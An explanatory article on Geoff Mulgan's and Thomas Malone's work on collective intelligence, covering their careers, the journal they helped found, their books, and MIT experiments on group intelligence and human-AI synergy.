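# Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and MIT research on collective intelligence

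## Who Mulgan and Malone are, and what they have done together

Collective intelligence is the capacity of a group, which may include machines, to act in ways that seem intelligent. Geoff Mulgan of University College London (UCL) and Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have both worked on it for much of their later careers. Mulgan came to it from running strategy units in the British government and then an innovation foundation, and Malone came to it from studying how companies organise work and how computers change that. In the early 2020s they helped start an academic journal and signed a proposal for an international body on artificial intelligence.

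GoodSAM, a smartphone app in the United Kingdom, is an everyday example of collective intelligence. It alerts a network of volunteers who back up the ambulance service to emergencies they would not otherwise know about, so that one of them can begin cardiopulmonary resuscitation on a heart attack victim before the ambulance arrives. The example comes from Nesta's *Using Collective Intelligence to Solve Public Problems*, a guide for public officials that defines collective intelligence, at its simplest, as humans, aided by machines, "becoming smarter acting together than doing so alone".

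Malone's definition is looser. URENIO's *MIT Center for Collective Intelligence* (2006) reported that his working definition in 2006 was groups of individuals doing things collectively that seem intelligent, and that he said collective intelligence in this sense is very old. In *Handbook of Collective Intelligence*, which they edited together, Malone and Michael Bernstein of Stanford give families, armies, countries and companies as examples. They count computer programs and whole organisations, as well as people, as possible members of a group, and they take "intelligent" to include perception, learning, judgment and problem solving.

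The two definitions can give different results for the same group. If a committee reaches a sensible decision that its best member would have reached alone, Malone would count this as collective intelligence because the committee acted in a way that seems intelligent. Nesta would not, because its definition requires the group to do better than its members would separately. Nesta also describes machines as helping people, whereas for Malone and Bernstein a machine can be a member of the group.

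### Two careers

Mulgan was a BBC reporter and co-founded the London think tank Demos before he went into government. Between 1997 and 2004 he directed the Performance and Innovation Unit and the Strategy Unit and was head of policy in the prime minister's office, according to the OECD's biography, *Geoff Mulgan*. He then became the first chief executive of the Young Foundation, which the Centre for Science and Policy's *Geoff Mulgan* describes as a centre for social innovation that combined research with new ventures and practical projects.

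From 2011 to 2019 Mulgan ran Nesta, a British foundation that makes grants and investments and runs experiments on social problems. In 2018 Nesta set up a Centre for Collective Intelligence Design to work out how best to combine human and machine intelligence for social purposes. He moved to UCL in February 2020. His chair there is in "Collective Intelligence, Public Policy and Social Innovation", though his policy work came first, by more than twenty years. His more recent work includes advising the European Parliament and developing frameworks for the global governance of AI, according to Salzburg Global's *Geoff Mulgan*.

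Malone has spent most of his career at MIT. He joined the faculty in 1983 from the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, according to GreenBiz's *Thomas Malone*, with a Stanford doctorate and degrees in applied mathematics, engineering and psychology. In his early papers, he studied what makes computer games fun and how people arrange their desks. He became known in management research for his work on coordination, meaning how the separate parts of a job are made to fit together, and on how firms and markets change when computers do some of the coordinating. According to his MIT Center for Collective Intelligence biography, *Thomas W. Malone*, he predicted much of the next 25 years of electronic buying and selling in a 1987 article. He founded an MIT Center for Coordination Science, co-directed a programme called "Inventing the Organizations of the 21st Century", and in 2004 summed up two decades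 of this research in his book *The Future of Work*.

Malone founded the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence (the Center) in 2006 as an outgrowth of that research, and he still directs it. Its launch announcement, which Open Access News' *MIT launches a Center for Collective Intelligence* (2006) reprinted in part, was about large numbers of people working together over the internet. Malone pointed to the success of Google and Wikipedia and thought the time "ripe for many more such systems". MIT's catalogue entry, *Center for Collective Intelligence*, now lists AI along with the internet as the two technologies most important to the Center's research. The faculty come from the management school, the Media Lab, the computer science and AI laboratory, and the department of brain and cognitive sciences.

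The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's guiding question has hardly changed in twenty years. As worded on the Center's *About* page, it is how to connect people and computers so that together they act more intelligently than any person, group or machine has before. This is more an ambition than a hypothesis. A hospital team using a diagnostic program might outperform every doctor on its staff and still fall short, because it would also have to outperform every earlier person, group and machine. The Center's staff use the word "supermind" for a group of individuals, human or machine, that acts together in ways that seem intelligent, and Malone used it as the title of his 2018 book.

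The Center has run public projects as well as experiments. The best known is the Climate CoLab, a series of online contests that invited people to propose ways of dealing with climate change, in some years with a $10,000 prize. Nesta later worked with city governments to gather ideas from the public in a similar way. In 2012, faculty at the Center began organising a conference series on collective intelligence, a decade before the field had a journal of that name.

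### Where their paths cross

Mulgan and Malone first overlapped at MIT in 1986–87, when Mulgan was there as a Harkness Fellow, on a scheme that brings Britons to the United States. Malone had been on the faculty for about three years. The date comes from Lobster, a polemical British magazine critical of Mulgan's political circle, though other biographies also mention an MIT fellowship. MIT is so large that the overlap is not evidence that the two men met, and the Center was not founded until two decades later.

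A weaker link dates from Mulgan's years at Nesta, when MIT Sloan Management Review, the magazine of the school where Malone teaches, ran an extract from Mulgan's book *Big Mind*. In *Five Principles for Organizing Collective Intelligence*, Mulgan retells a story from Thucydides about soldiers who each counted the bricks in the wall of a besieged town and compared their totals to build ladders of the right height. Magazines print extracts from many people's books, so this one shows only that readers of management research at MIT could come across his ideas.

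The first documented work that connects Malone with Nesta, which Mulgan had led, is the guide that supplied the GoodSAM example. Nesta produced it during the COVID-19 pandemic with The Governance Lab (GovLab), a research group at New York University. Malone sat on the guide's twelve-member advisory board, as did Cecilia Nicolini, a colleague from the Center. The board helped the researchers find cases and finish the written outputs. Malone was neither an author nor a subject of study. Mulgan had left Nesta by the time the guide came out, and he is not listed on the board or among the other contributors whom Nesta thanks. Peter Baeck, who co-headed Nesta's design centre, wrote the foreword.

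The guide shows what collective intelligence means to people who run public services. The researchers interviewed about three dozen officials, platform builders and community managers on six continents and wrote up 30 cases. In Lakewood, Colorado, a city planner who had no money for residents' ideas about sustainability set up a programme in which residents carried out the ideas themselves, with technical advice and help with grants from the city. Nearly 21,000 people have taken part since 2012. In Louisville, Kentucky, more than 1,000 residents helped map what triggers asthma and other lung disease, using inhalers with sensors that recorded where and when people needed them. The city used the data to plan tree planting and zoning. In the pilot, participants' use of rescue inhalers reportedly fell by an average of 82 per cent over twelve months.

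These stories are encouraging, but the way Nesta and GovLab gathered them limits what they can prove. Most of the cases were suggested by practitioners and scholars, who naturally suggest projects that went well. Such a collection can show how a successful project works but not how often such projects succeed. Nesta says fairly openly that many projects are short-lived, and that only ten of the 30 had lasted, outlived a change of political administration or succeeded at scale.

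### The journal

Mulgan's and Malone's names first appear together in the founding of the journal *Collective Intelligence*. Complexity Digest's notice *Collective Intelligence* (January 2021) listed the four editors-in-chief: Jessica Flack of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems; Panos Ipeirotis of New York University; Scott Page of the University of Michigan; and Mulgan. According to Nesta's announcement of the journal, Malone's role was to work with the four editors to recruit the associate editors and the editorial board. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, and the publisher SAGE jointly own the journal, and Nesta supports it.

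Before the launch, the Santa Fe Institute called the journal's four editors "Founding Editors" and mentioned Malone as a collaborator. When the first issue appeared in autumn 2022, the institute listed the four as editors-in-chief and Malone as "Founding Editor". The Center counts the journal among the things its faculty did to create the field. That is generous to Malone, since none of the four editors-in-chief works there, but he did help with the board and had been running conferences for ten years.

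Mulgan, Malone and the other three editors all signed the editorial in the journal's first issue. Its subject is collective intelligence, which appears in ant swarms, human crowds, bacteria and networked computers. Such groups often, though not always, make better choices than their members would alone, and the editors hoped the journal would help to uncover the underlying principles. Scholars have been interested in the phenomenon since at least the 1700s, but the field is still underdeveloped compared with other parts of complex systems research, according to the Santa Fe Institute's account of the launch. The editors argued that a better understanding would help people design the systems they depend on to solve shared problems, and the institute gives pandemics and climate change as examples.

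The four editors-in-chief had described the gap more specifically when they announced the journal. They wrote that the internet had provided powerful new means of using collective intelligence, but that understanding of how intelligence emerges and operates, "particularly among large populations", was still at an early stage. Researchers whose work falls between computer science, biology, economics and psychology also had trouble finding anywhere to publish it. The editors therefore opened the journal to all those disciplines and to reports by practitioners, each with a short commentary on what it means for practice or for research. This arrangement seems to reflect Nesta's interests.

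This programme treats groups of people and machines as one kind of collective among many. Flack listed "hybrid human-AI systems" along with molecular and neural systems, sports teams and economies, and the first issue carried papers on human, insect and machine collectives and on the growing influence of AI. Malone's Center, by contrast, has included computers in its guiding question since 2006. The journal depends on the idea that results about one kind of group will carry over to others. The editors present this as a hope, and it is an open question whether bacteria in a biofilm and an office team with an AI assistant obey any common principle.

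In 2023 Mulgan, Malone and four co-authors proposed a Global AI Observatory, an international body that would gather facts about AI.

### Colleagues in a field

There is no record that Mulgan ever held a post or an advisory role at the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence. He is not on the Center's *People* page from November 2026 or its list from December 2025. The affiliated faculty from outside MIT work at Carnegie Mellon, Boston University and Geisinger, an American health system, and none work at UCL. These lists are too recent to show who advised the Center fifteen years ago, but the OECD biography, which covers Mulgan's posts and fellowships, doesn't mention a role there either. His visiting position in the area was at Harvard.

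There is also little sign of joint research. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's list of Malone's selected publications includes nothing written with Mulgan. The articles on that list stop in December 2020, so there could be a later paper, but the pair's only known joint writing since then is a journal editorial and a policy proposal, neither of which reports an experiment. By contrast, Malone's sustained research partnership with Anita Woolley, an organisational psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, accounts for about a dozen papers, chapters and articles on the same list, beginning with a 2010 study of group performance in *Science*.

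Malone's collaboration with Mulgan has been looser. They helped to build the same field, mostly through institutions and with other people, and they made one policy proposal. The editorial has five signatories and the proposal six, and the bylines do not show who wrote what. They are good evidence that Mulgan and Malone agreed on each text, but they do not indicate that Mulgan took any part in the experiments at MIT.

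## How each man explains thinking by groups of people and machines

Mulgan's *Big Mind* (2017) and Malone's *Superminds* (2018) both cover companies, governments, online crowds and what computers add to them. Malone asks what forms a group can take and how computers could improve each one. Mulgan starts by asking why organisations full of clever people and clever machines so often do foolish things.

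### Malone's superminds

In *Superminds*, Malone sorts groups into five kinds by how they make decisions: hierarchies, markets, democracies, communities and ecosystems. He credits the first four with almost all human achievement in business, government and science. In a hierarchy, people with authority decide, and they delegate smaller decisions to those below them. In a democracy, the members vote. In a market, buyers and sellers agree their own trades, and the overall result, such as how much bread a city bakes, is the sum of those trades. Members of a community reach an informal consensus, and shared norms and concern for their reputations keep them to it. An ecosystem has no agreed rules for cooperation, so whoever has the most power gets their way, and the groups that cope best survive.

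Real groups mix these forms. In a 2012 talk for Edge, a website where scientists present their ideas, Malone said his team had collected more than 200 interesting cases of collective intelligence and looked for recurring design patterns. They found about 19, which they called "genes". For example, anyone could contribute code to the Linux operating system (the "crowd" gene), but Linus Torvalds and a few lieutenants decided what went into each new version (the "hierarchy" gene). In principle, someone designing a new group could choose from them. But the list has the same weakness as the 30 cases in Nesta's guide, because the patterns may be just as common in groups that failed.

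Malone divides the mental work of any group into five processes: creating possible courses of action, deciding between them, sensing what is happening outside, remembering the past and learning from experience. The list would apply equally well to a single person. A manager can use it as a checklist, asking who or what now does each job in the group. A manager at a supermarket chain might find that the chain senses demand through its tills, remembers it in sales records and leaves buying decisions to its managers, but that nobody is responsible for learning from bad purchases.

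Computers can take four roles in this work. A computer is a tool when a person directs it at each step, as with a spreadsheet. An assistant works without constant attention towards a goal someone has set, and may take some initiative. A peer does the same kind of work as the human members, like a trading program that buys and sells in the same market as human traders. A manager assigns or coordinates other people's work, as a traffic light does for drivers in a very simple way. These roles depend more on the machine's place in the group than on its ability, so the same language model could be a lawyer's assistant and a courier's manager.

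Malone thinks computers can make groups more intelligent through AI but "perhaps even more importantly" through what he calls hyperconnectivity, which means connecting people at massive scale and in new ways. Google and Wikipedia were his early examples. Google's search engine draws on links that millions of people have put in their own web pages. Thousands of volunteers wrote Wikipedia with almost no central control. Its software stores the text and lets people edit it, but the intelligence comes from the contributors, who previously had no easy way of working together. On this view, a great deal of human ability goes unused because the people who have it cannot easily find each other.

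The argument also depends on how limited computers were. As a student in the early 1970s, Malone read an article by Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, and worried that the field would solve all its problems before he graduated. Forty years later many remained unsolved, and in the Edge talk he concluded that it was "not cheating" to have people solve part of a problem. Computers can now do far more of the work, so the balance between AI and hyperconnectivity may have shifted since he wrote. The two are also hard to compare, because AI systems increasingly do the connecting by translating, summarising and matching people to tasks.

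### Mulgan's bigger mind

Mulgan (2017), in *Big Mind*, asks why smart technologies do not automatically produce smart results. Part of his answer is that thinking combines several functions, and technology has improved some much more than others. In an extract from the book, Nesta's *Collective intelligence as humanity's biggest challenge*, he lists observation, analysis, creativity, memory, judgement and wisdom. Elsewhere he adds prediction and the coordination of movement. He calls combinations of these functions "multiplicative rather than additive", because their value comes from the connections between them. He gives no formula, but in multiplication, if one factor is close to zero, so is the product. Similarly, an agency with excellent sensors but no memory will keep observing the same mistake because it cannot learn from earlier observations.

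This list overlaps with Malone's five processes, but Mulgan separates judgement and wisdom from the rest. A group can decide quickly and consistently and still decide badly. Malone accepts the point, and said in 2012 that humanity's choices should be "not just smart, but also wise", but his scheme has no separate category for wisdom. Mulgan returned to wisdom in *Loops for Wisdom* (2021), which offers schools, companies and governments a framework for becoming wiser.

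Mulgan uses the word "assemblies" for bodies that apply all these functions to one problem, such as health or migration. He says they are rare and often fragile. They take money and staff, and in many fields nobody sees it as their job to build one. He rejects the idea that a more networked world becomes more intelligent by organising itself, though he sees some truth in it. He says most of the money for large-scale thinking tools has come from the military, finance, marketing and electoral politics, where spotting a small variation early can be worth a lot. As a result, he says, the technology has become much better at seeing and matching than at understanding, and fields such as mental health and the environment have missed out.

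Mulgan's five principles describe how a group should organise its functions. The most important is the autonomy of intelligence, which he defines, as quoted in Hodges' Model's *ii Big Mind* (2025), a post on a health-care blog, as giving the elements of intelligence free rein and not letting them give way too easily to ego, hierarchy, assumption or ownership. The other four principles are that a group should use its capabilities in balance, focus on what matters at the right level of detail, reflect on its own thinking and learn from it, and integrate what it knows so that it can act. In the extract that MIT Sloan Management Review printed, Mulgan says the most common reason fields act foolishly is that they have failed to protect autonomy. Powerful people may override the truth, incentives may distort it (as often happens in finance), or members may be too loyal to speak up.

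Thornton (2018), in a book review for Civil Service World, a magazine for British officials, recognised the problem from his own experience of government, where departments too often screen out signals from the front line before they reach the top. Mulgan's remedy is to create independent groups such as the What Works centres, which he helped to set up and which review evidence for the British government. Thornton thought the centres did a good job but said that ministers do not respect autonomy enough, citing the dismissal of the head of the Parole Board. This is a difficulty for Mulgan because the people who have to grant a body its independence are often the ones it is supposed to contradict.

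### Starting from the result

Mulgan applied these ideas to AI in *Intelligence as an outcome not an input*, an essay from his time at the foundation Nesta. He would start with the result people want and work backwards to the tools, whereas technologists, he argues, tend to start with a tool and look for problems it might solve. Starting with the tool may lead designers to improve one part of a system and make the whole worse. His example is Facebook, which he says optimised for clicks in a way that badly damaged "a neighbouring system, democracy".

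He concludes that practical intelligence will nearly always be a hybrid of people and machines, since AI is good at prediction from large datasets but, in his view, offers little where people must make nuanced judgements under uncertainty. He also concludes that combining the two takes careful design, including incentives to share information, agreed categories and defences against bias, and that people and machines need to supervise each other. In a hospital, for instance, a pharmacist might check a program's recommended dose, while the program warns a tired doctor about two drugs that interact badly.

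Mulgan's third conclusion is that a system has to keep learning, which he describes as three loops. In first-loop learning, a system adjusts an existing procedure to new data, as when a delivery company updates its estimates of traffic. In second-loop learning, people realise that their categories no longer fit the world and create new ones. Third-loop learning redesigns the whole system of thought: who observes, who remembers, who decides and how they are connected. Mulgan wrote that AI had a lot to contribute to the first loop, little to the second and even less to the third.

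The essay's complaint is more persuasive than its method. Mulgan says he searched "long and hard, without success" for genuinely outcome-based approaches to AI, and that people who claim to do holistic design go silent when he asks how. But he offers little method of his own beyond advice to work backwards. He also says that investment in AI is many thousands of times greater than investment in collective intelligence, and that moving even 1 per cent of it would bring big gains. If the ratio were 5,000 to one, that 1 per cent would be 50 times the smaller field's whole budget, and such a small field might struggle to spend it well.

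### An invented example: closing the schools

Suppose that a respiratory illness is spreading through a city and the health agency has until Friday to decide whether to close the schools. It has a week of test results, absence records from 120 schools and a program that forecasts that closing them would cut new infections by about a fifth, with a wide margin of error. The example fits both men's work. In a piece for Sitra, the Finnish innovation fund, Mulgan cited systems that combine mass observation with predictive algorithms to stop epidemics as a recent example of collective intelligence.

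An official using Malone's scheme would first ask what kind of group should decide. The agency's director could order the closure, which is fastest. The city council could vote, which takes longer but may make parents more willing to comply. The city could let families choose between classroom and online lessons, as in a market, but each family would tend to ignore the risk its choice creates for others. Teachers and parents could also agree that any child with a cough stays at home. If nobody has clear authority, the city has an ecosystem, and the mayor, the employers and the teachers' union will push for what they want until the strongest wins.

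The official would then consider what role the forecasting program could play. It could be a tool that epidemiologists run when they need it, or an assistant that monitors the absence records overnight and raises an alarm. As a peer, it would submit a forecast that the agency averages with those of human experts. As a manager, it would send testing teams to particular schools. Because Malone stresses hyperconnectivity, the official would also turn to the school nurses. The 120 nurses are not normally all asked a question at once, but a shared online channel could reach them within a day, and they may already know that most of the sick children attend the same after-school clubs.

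Mulgan's scheme begins with the desired outcome, such as the fewest serious illnesses for the least lost schooling, so closing schools is one option among several. An official using it would ask whether the epidemiologists can publish a forecast that the mayor dislikes, and whether anyone still has the records from the last closure. The program would update its forecast as test results arrive. Officials might then notice that "open" and "closed" are poor categories, because the illness spreads in clubs and canteens, and start sorting activities by risk. After the epidemic, the city might set up a permanent team of nurses, teachers and statisticians to watch for outbreaks. These last three steps correspond to the three loops. Officials and the program would also supervise each other. Officials would check the program's assumptions about how children spread the illness, and the program would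 flag two districts with the same infection rate but different rules.

Malone's scheme classes a hierarchy whose staff are afraid of the director as the same type of supermind as one whose staff speak freely. The difference matters a great deal here, because only the second is likely to hear about the clubs in time. Mulgan would look for that fear first, but his principles do not determine who should make the decision on Friday, or whether it should be an order or a vote. The agency cannot use either scheme to decide how many weeks of school it should give up to keep one child out of hospital.

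### Objections to the two books

Thornton thought that *Big Mind* touched on uncertainty without really exploring it. He wrote that governments tend to misapply scientific methods and end up with false certainty, and that most of their problems have no scientific answer, however many clever people and tools they assemble. The school case supports his view, because better sensors and a better-connected staff would narrow the forecast's margin of error, but the director would still have to act before anyone knew whether closure works.

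Christopher Watts was more critical in his review of *Big Mind* for a journal of social simulation. Mulgan often warns that an organisation can have too much of something, such as exploring new ideas, and then gives cases of organisations with too little. Watts objected that this doesn't help managers tell whether they have too much or too little. He also thought it over-optimistic to expect one theory to cover groups, firms and whole societies, and criticised the lack of discussion of rival theories. Mulgan himself had complained in an earlier paper in *Philosophy & Technology* that the field had surprisingly few usable theories and that many fashionable claims had not survived scrutiny.

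*Superminds* is open to some of the same objections. Malone's scheme also has to cover everything from a small team to a national economy, and his types are so broad that most large organisations contain several. He offers a designer more to work with than Mulgan does, because a manager can choose between holding a vote and giving an order. But he does not yet have a theory that predicts which option will work best. The comments on the Center's page for *Superminds* are endorsements. Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who originated the idea of a technological singularity, credited Malone with laying the foundation for "the systems engineering of superminds". Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, said that the book explains why AI works best in combination with people. Malone's Center later tested that claim by experiment.

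Watts's last objection is a bigger problem for Malone than for Mulgan. He wondered whether, in an age of fake news and automated accounts, information technology still makes people collectively smarter or mainly helps those with extreme views find each other. Hyperconnectivity does both. Malone himself said in 2012 that collective stupidity is "just as possible as collective intelligence". But if most of the gain comes from connecting people, it matters a great deal what makes a connected group smart or stupid.

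An essay in Evonomics, an online economics magazine, argues that people naively expect collective intelligence to emerge from complex interactions, when it needs selection at the level of the group. Groups that think badly must change or lose out to groups that think well. Neither man develops this idea much. Mulgan agrees that intelligence rarely emerges unaided, but he trusts deliberate organisation to produce it. A public agency may have little reason to take his advice if it faces no competitor and keeps its budget after a bad decision.

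### Combination, replacement and the AI of 2026

Both men would rather combine people with AI than replace people with it, because each sees intelligence as several kinds of work and expects people and machines to be good at different parts. *The potential and challenges of AI for collective intelligence* (Riedl, De Cremer and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal Mulgan and Malone helped to found, treats AI both as a tool and as an actor that contributes directly to solving a problem. This is close to Malone's distinction between tools and peers.

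Malone starts with the design of the group and asks which role a computer could play in it, while Mulgan starts with the institution around the technology and asks why it might waste what the technology offers. Mulgan's *A theory of collective stupidity in organisations* (2025), published in the journal *Organization Studies*, examines this failure and proposes remedies. In *Generative shared intelligence and the future shape of government* (2024), he argued that governments need to mobilise a shared intelligence of their own. By August 2026 he had turned to the companies that build AI. In *The AI distraction machine* (2026), he accuses technology leaders of paying for ethics centres, but never for centres on governance, in order to put off enforceable rules. To raise money, he says, they have to stress how much AI will transform the world, but the more it does, the less plausible it is that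 private companies should guide it.

Some of Mulgan's older claims about AI's abilities no longer hold. In the Nesta essay he wrote that "there is no AI on the planet" that could design a new operating system for how, say, a city's traffic should think. In 2026 an official can ask an AI system to propose new categories for a confusing set of case records, or to draft a plan for who should collect the data, who should check it and who should decide. The system can also simulate the plan and run parts of it through a team of AI agents. AI now contributes to the second and third loops. In the school example, it could have suggested sorting activities by risk before any official thought of it.

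Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) go further in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*. They suggest that artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. The blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) describes a similar idea as part of the AI industry's narrative. If Bratton and colleagues are right, machines could make up most of a system of thought and do much of its redesign. They add that people will have to learn to orchestrate and govern such networks. Mulgan said something very similar about human groups in 2017.

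A weaker version of Mulgan's claim still stands. Drafting a new system for a city is different from getting the city to adopt it. Adoption means a department gives up control of its data, a council changes its rules and somebody takes the blame if the plan fails. An AI system can help draft the rules and persuade the council, but it has no authority to take these steps unless people give it some. In his essay *Robots are questions as well as answers* (2026), Mulgan similarly says that robots raise questions that are much more social and political than technological.

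In *AI, AGI and the future*, a 2026 essay about life with "super-intelligent machines", Mulgan no longer bases his argument on what AI cannot do. He now defines intelligence as the ability to choose between options, so it makes sense only in relation to a purpose and an environment. He argues that wasps, bears, humans and machines have different goals, and that no calculus could put them all on one scale. He concludes that AI will not "solve the problems of running a society in a neat new maths". He expects people and AI to shape each other as species do in a forest, with predators, diseases and periodic fires.

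This argument is stronger than the one in the Nesta essay because it would still hold if machines became more capable. But it is hard to reconcile with Mulgan's earlier work. In Malone's terms, a forest is an ecosystem, the one kind of supermind with no agreed rules for cooperation, whereas Mulgan has argued for years that groups need conscious orchestration. It also does not follow that a society cannot settle conflicts between values that have no common scale. Parents who care most about lost schooling and parents who care most about infection may never agree on how to weigh one against the other, but a city council can still vote on what to do.

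## What the MIT experiments show about groups and AI

Malone argued that much of the gain comes from connecting people, and he and his colleagues had started studying what makes a connected group smart eight years before *Superminds* came out. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) borrowed their method from intelligence testing. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. Woolley, Malone and their three co-authors asked whether the same is true of groups.

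### An intelligence test for groups

In the first study, 40 groups of three people worked together for up to five hours. They brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a text. As a final test, they played checkers against a computer. In the second study, 152 groups of two to five people did a wider range of tasks and finished with an architectural design problem. The two studies involved 699 people, and no group had an AI member.

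The researchers then measured the correlations between groups' scores on different tasks, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the first study the average correlation between two tasks was 0.28, so a group that did well on one task had a modest tendency to do well on another. The researchers also used factor analysis, which searches for hidden quantities that could account for such correlations. The first factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores and the next for only 18 per cent. In the second study the figures were 44 and 20 per cent. Woolley and colleagues took the large first factor as evidence of a collective intelligence factor, a single number for each group that predicts how well it does across many kinds of task.

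The 43 per cent is less impressive than it sounds because it mostly reflects the modest average correlation between tasks. With five tasks, a factor would account for 20 per cent of the variation even if the scores were unrelated. If every pair of tasks correlated at exactly 0.28, the first factor's share would be (1 + 4 × 0.28) ÷ 5, or about 42 per cent. How well the factor predicts a new task is a better test. Its correlation with the checkers score was 0.52, so it accounted for 27 per cent of the variation. For the design problem, the correlation was 0.28, as Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) note in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, so the factor accounted for only 8 per cent.

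The paper became famous for its findings about which groups scored highly. The factor had a correlation of just 0.15 with the average intelligence of a group's members and 0.19 with that of its cleverest member. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict it. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26) and if they shared the talking evenly. In the groups that wore badges to record who spoke, the correlation between the factor and uneven turn-taking was −0.41. Groups with more women also did better (0.23), which the researchers put down largely to women's higher scores on the eyes test. But the researchers did not experimentally vary how evenly groups shared the talking, so it is unclear whether sharing it makes a group smarter or people talk more evenly when the work is going well.

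### The dispute over the factor

Crede and Howardson published the main challenge in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017). They reanalysed six samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. In the first of the original studies, for example, it accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation on the visual puzzles (a correlation of 0.86) but about 14 per cent on brainstorming (0.38), so it would do little to help a manager predict which team would have the most ideas. Crede and Howardson also suspected that some groups had hardly tried. Such groups would score badly on every task, and enough of them would produce correlations between tasks even if all the groups had the same ability.

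Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that their critics had misread the evidence and that the data did not support low effort as an explanation, though they agreed that the measures needed improving. Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Malone and Woolley, gave a fuller answer in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). They pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found strong support for a general factor, which also predicted performance on tasks outside the test. How a group worked together best predicted its score, followed by its members' skill and then its composition. Individual ability therefore matters more in this account than it seemed to in 2010.

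The weakness of the reply is that all 22 studies were the team's own. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 19 samples from different authors and found that only Woolley and her collaborators had fully reproduced the factor, succeeding in every attempt, while all independent attempts had failed in part or completely. The factor's average correlation with performance on other tasks was 0.26. The correlation for members' average IQ was only 0.06 in the few samples that measured it, but earlier and larger reviews of group performance had put that figure at 0.28.

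Later work has moved away from a single factor. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, found that two factors fitted their results better than one, though they had only 29 groups. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, used data on the same number of studies, groups and people as the 2021 paper and found a general factor made up of collective memory, attention and reasoning. These parts look much like the mental functions listed in *Superminds* and *Big Mind*. Groups probably differ in some fairly general way, at least on tasks like these. It is much less certain whether that difference is separate from the members' abilities, and it will remain so until researchers outside the original circle can reproduce the result.

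### Two tests for adding AI

The 2010 groups had no machines in them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, took up the other half of the Center's question by collecting experiments in which a person and an AI system did a task together. They applied two tests. Let H be the average score of people working alone, A the score of the AI alone and T the score of the two together. Then:

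Human augmentation = T − H

Human-AI synergy = T − max(H, A)

The term max(H, A) is the larger of the two. A positive result on the first test means that people do better with the AI than without it. A positive result on the second means that the combination also beats the AI alone. To compare experiments that used different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues calculated an effect size called Hedges' *g*, dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the scores and applying a slight correction for small samples.

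They illustrate the difference with two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews, and in the other they classified pictures of birds. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
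| Bird pictures | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |

A hotel website that compared its moderators with and without the program would see a gain of 14 points, but the program alone would do even better. In the bird task, people working with an AI of the same quality did much better than either did alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Some arithmetic supports this. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on about 88 per cent of the hotel reviews and 95 per cent of the birds, and a perfect judge of which to believe would reach those scores. The people identifying birds came within five percentage points of that score, while those reading reviews fell 19 points short. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that synergy could never occur if a combination scored the average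 of people alone and the AI alone. They attribute the gain to choosing well between the two in each case.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126 papers. Of these, 74 reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together, giving 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. On average, people did better with AI than without it (augmentation), by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74 per cent of people without it. But there was no synergy on average, because the combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

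Results varied widely around the average. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Synergy was −0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The figure for creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could easily be zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks may do better because they mix inspiration with routine filling-in, so the person and the AI can each do part of the work. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person usually made the final choice.

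They found no significant benefit from having the AI explain its advice or state its confidence, two features that designers had worked hard on. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same 74 papers, offers a reason. Most of the experimenters never told people whether their answers were right. Explanations were associated with positive synergy in studies where people got this feedback and with negative synergy in studies where they did not. Without feedback, people may have no way to learn when the AI is reliable, however well it explains its advice. Because the comparison is between different studies, it is more a lead for new experiments than a result, but it fits Mulgan's insistence that a system of people and machines has to keep learning.

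The synergy test is also slightly biased against the combination. The better of two measured scores tends to be inflated by chance, so the combination has to beat a slightly inflated score when people and AI perform similarly. This can hardly explain a loss of 0.54. A more practical objection is that accuracy isn't all that matters. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a hospital might keep a doctor in the process even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided the doctor catches the rare mistakes that kill people.

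### The same question with generative AI

The systems in the 2024 paper were mostly older kinds of AI that classified or predicted, and nothing in it was newer than mid-2023. The paper described generative AI, which produces text and images, as a promising place to look for synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) followed this up in *AutoAnalysis*, using teams of AI agents to search the literature, read the papers and extract the numbers. The agents will repeat the work as new studies appear. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

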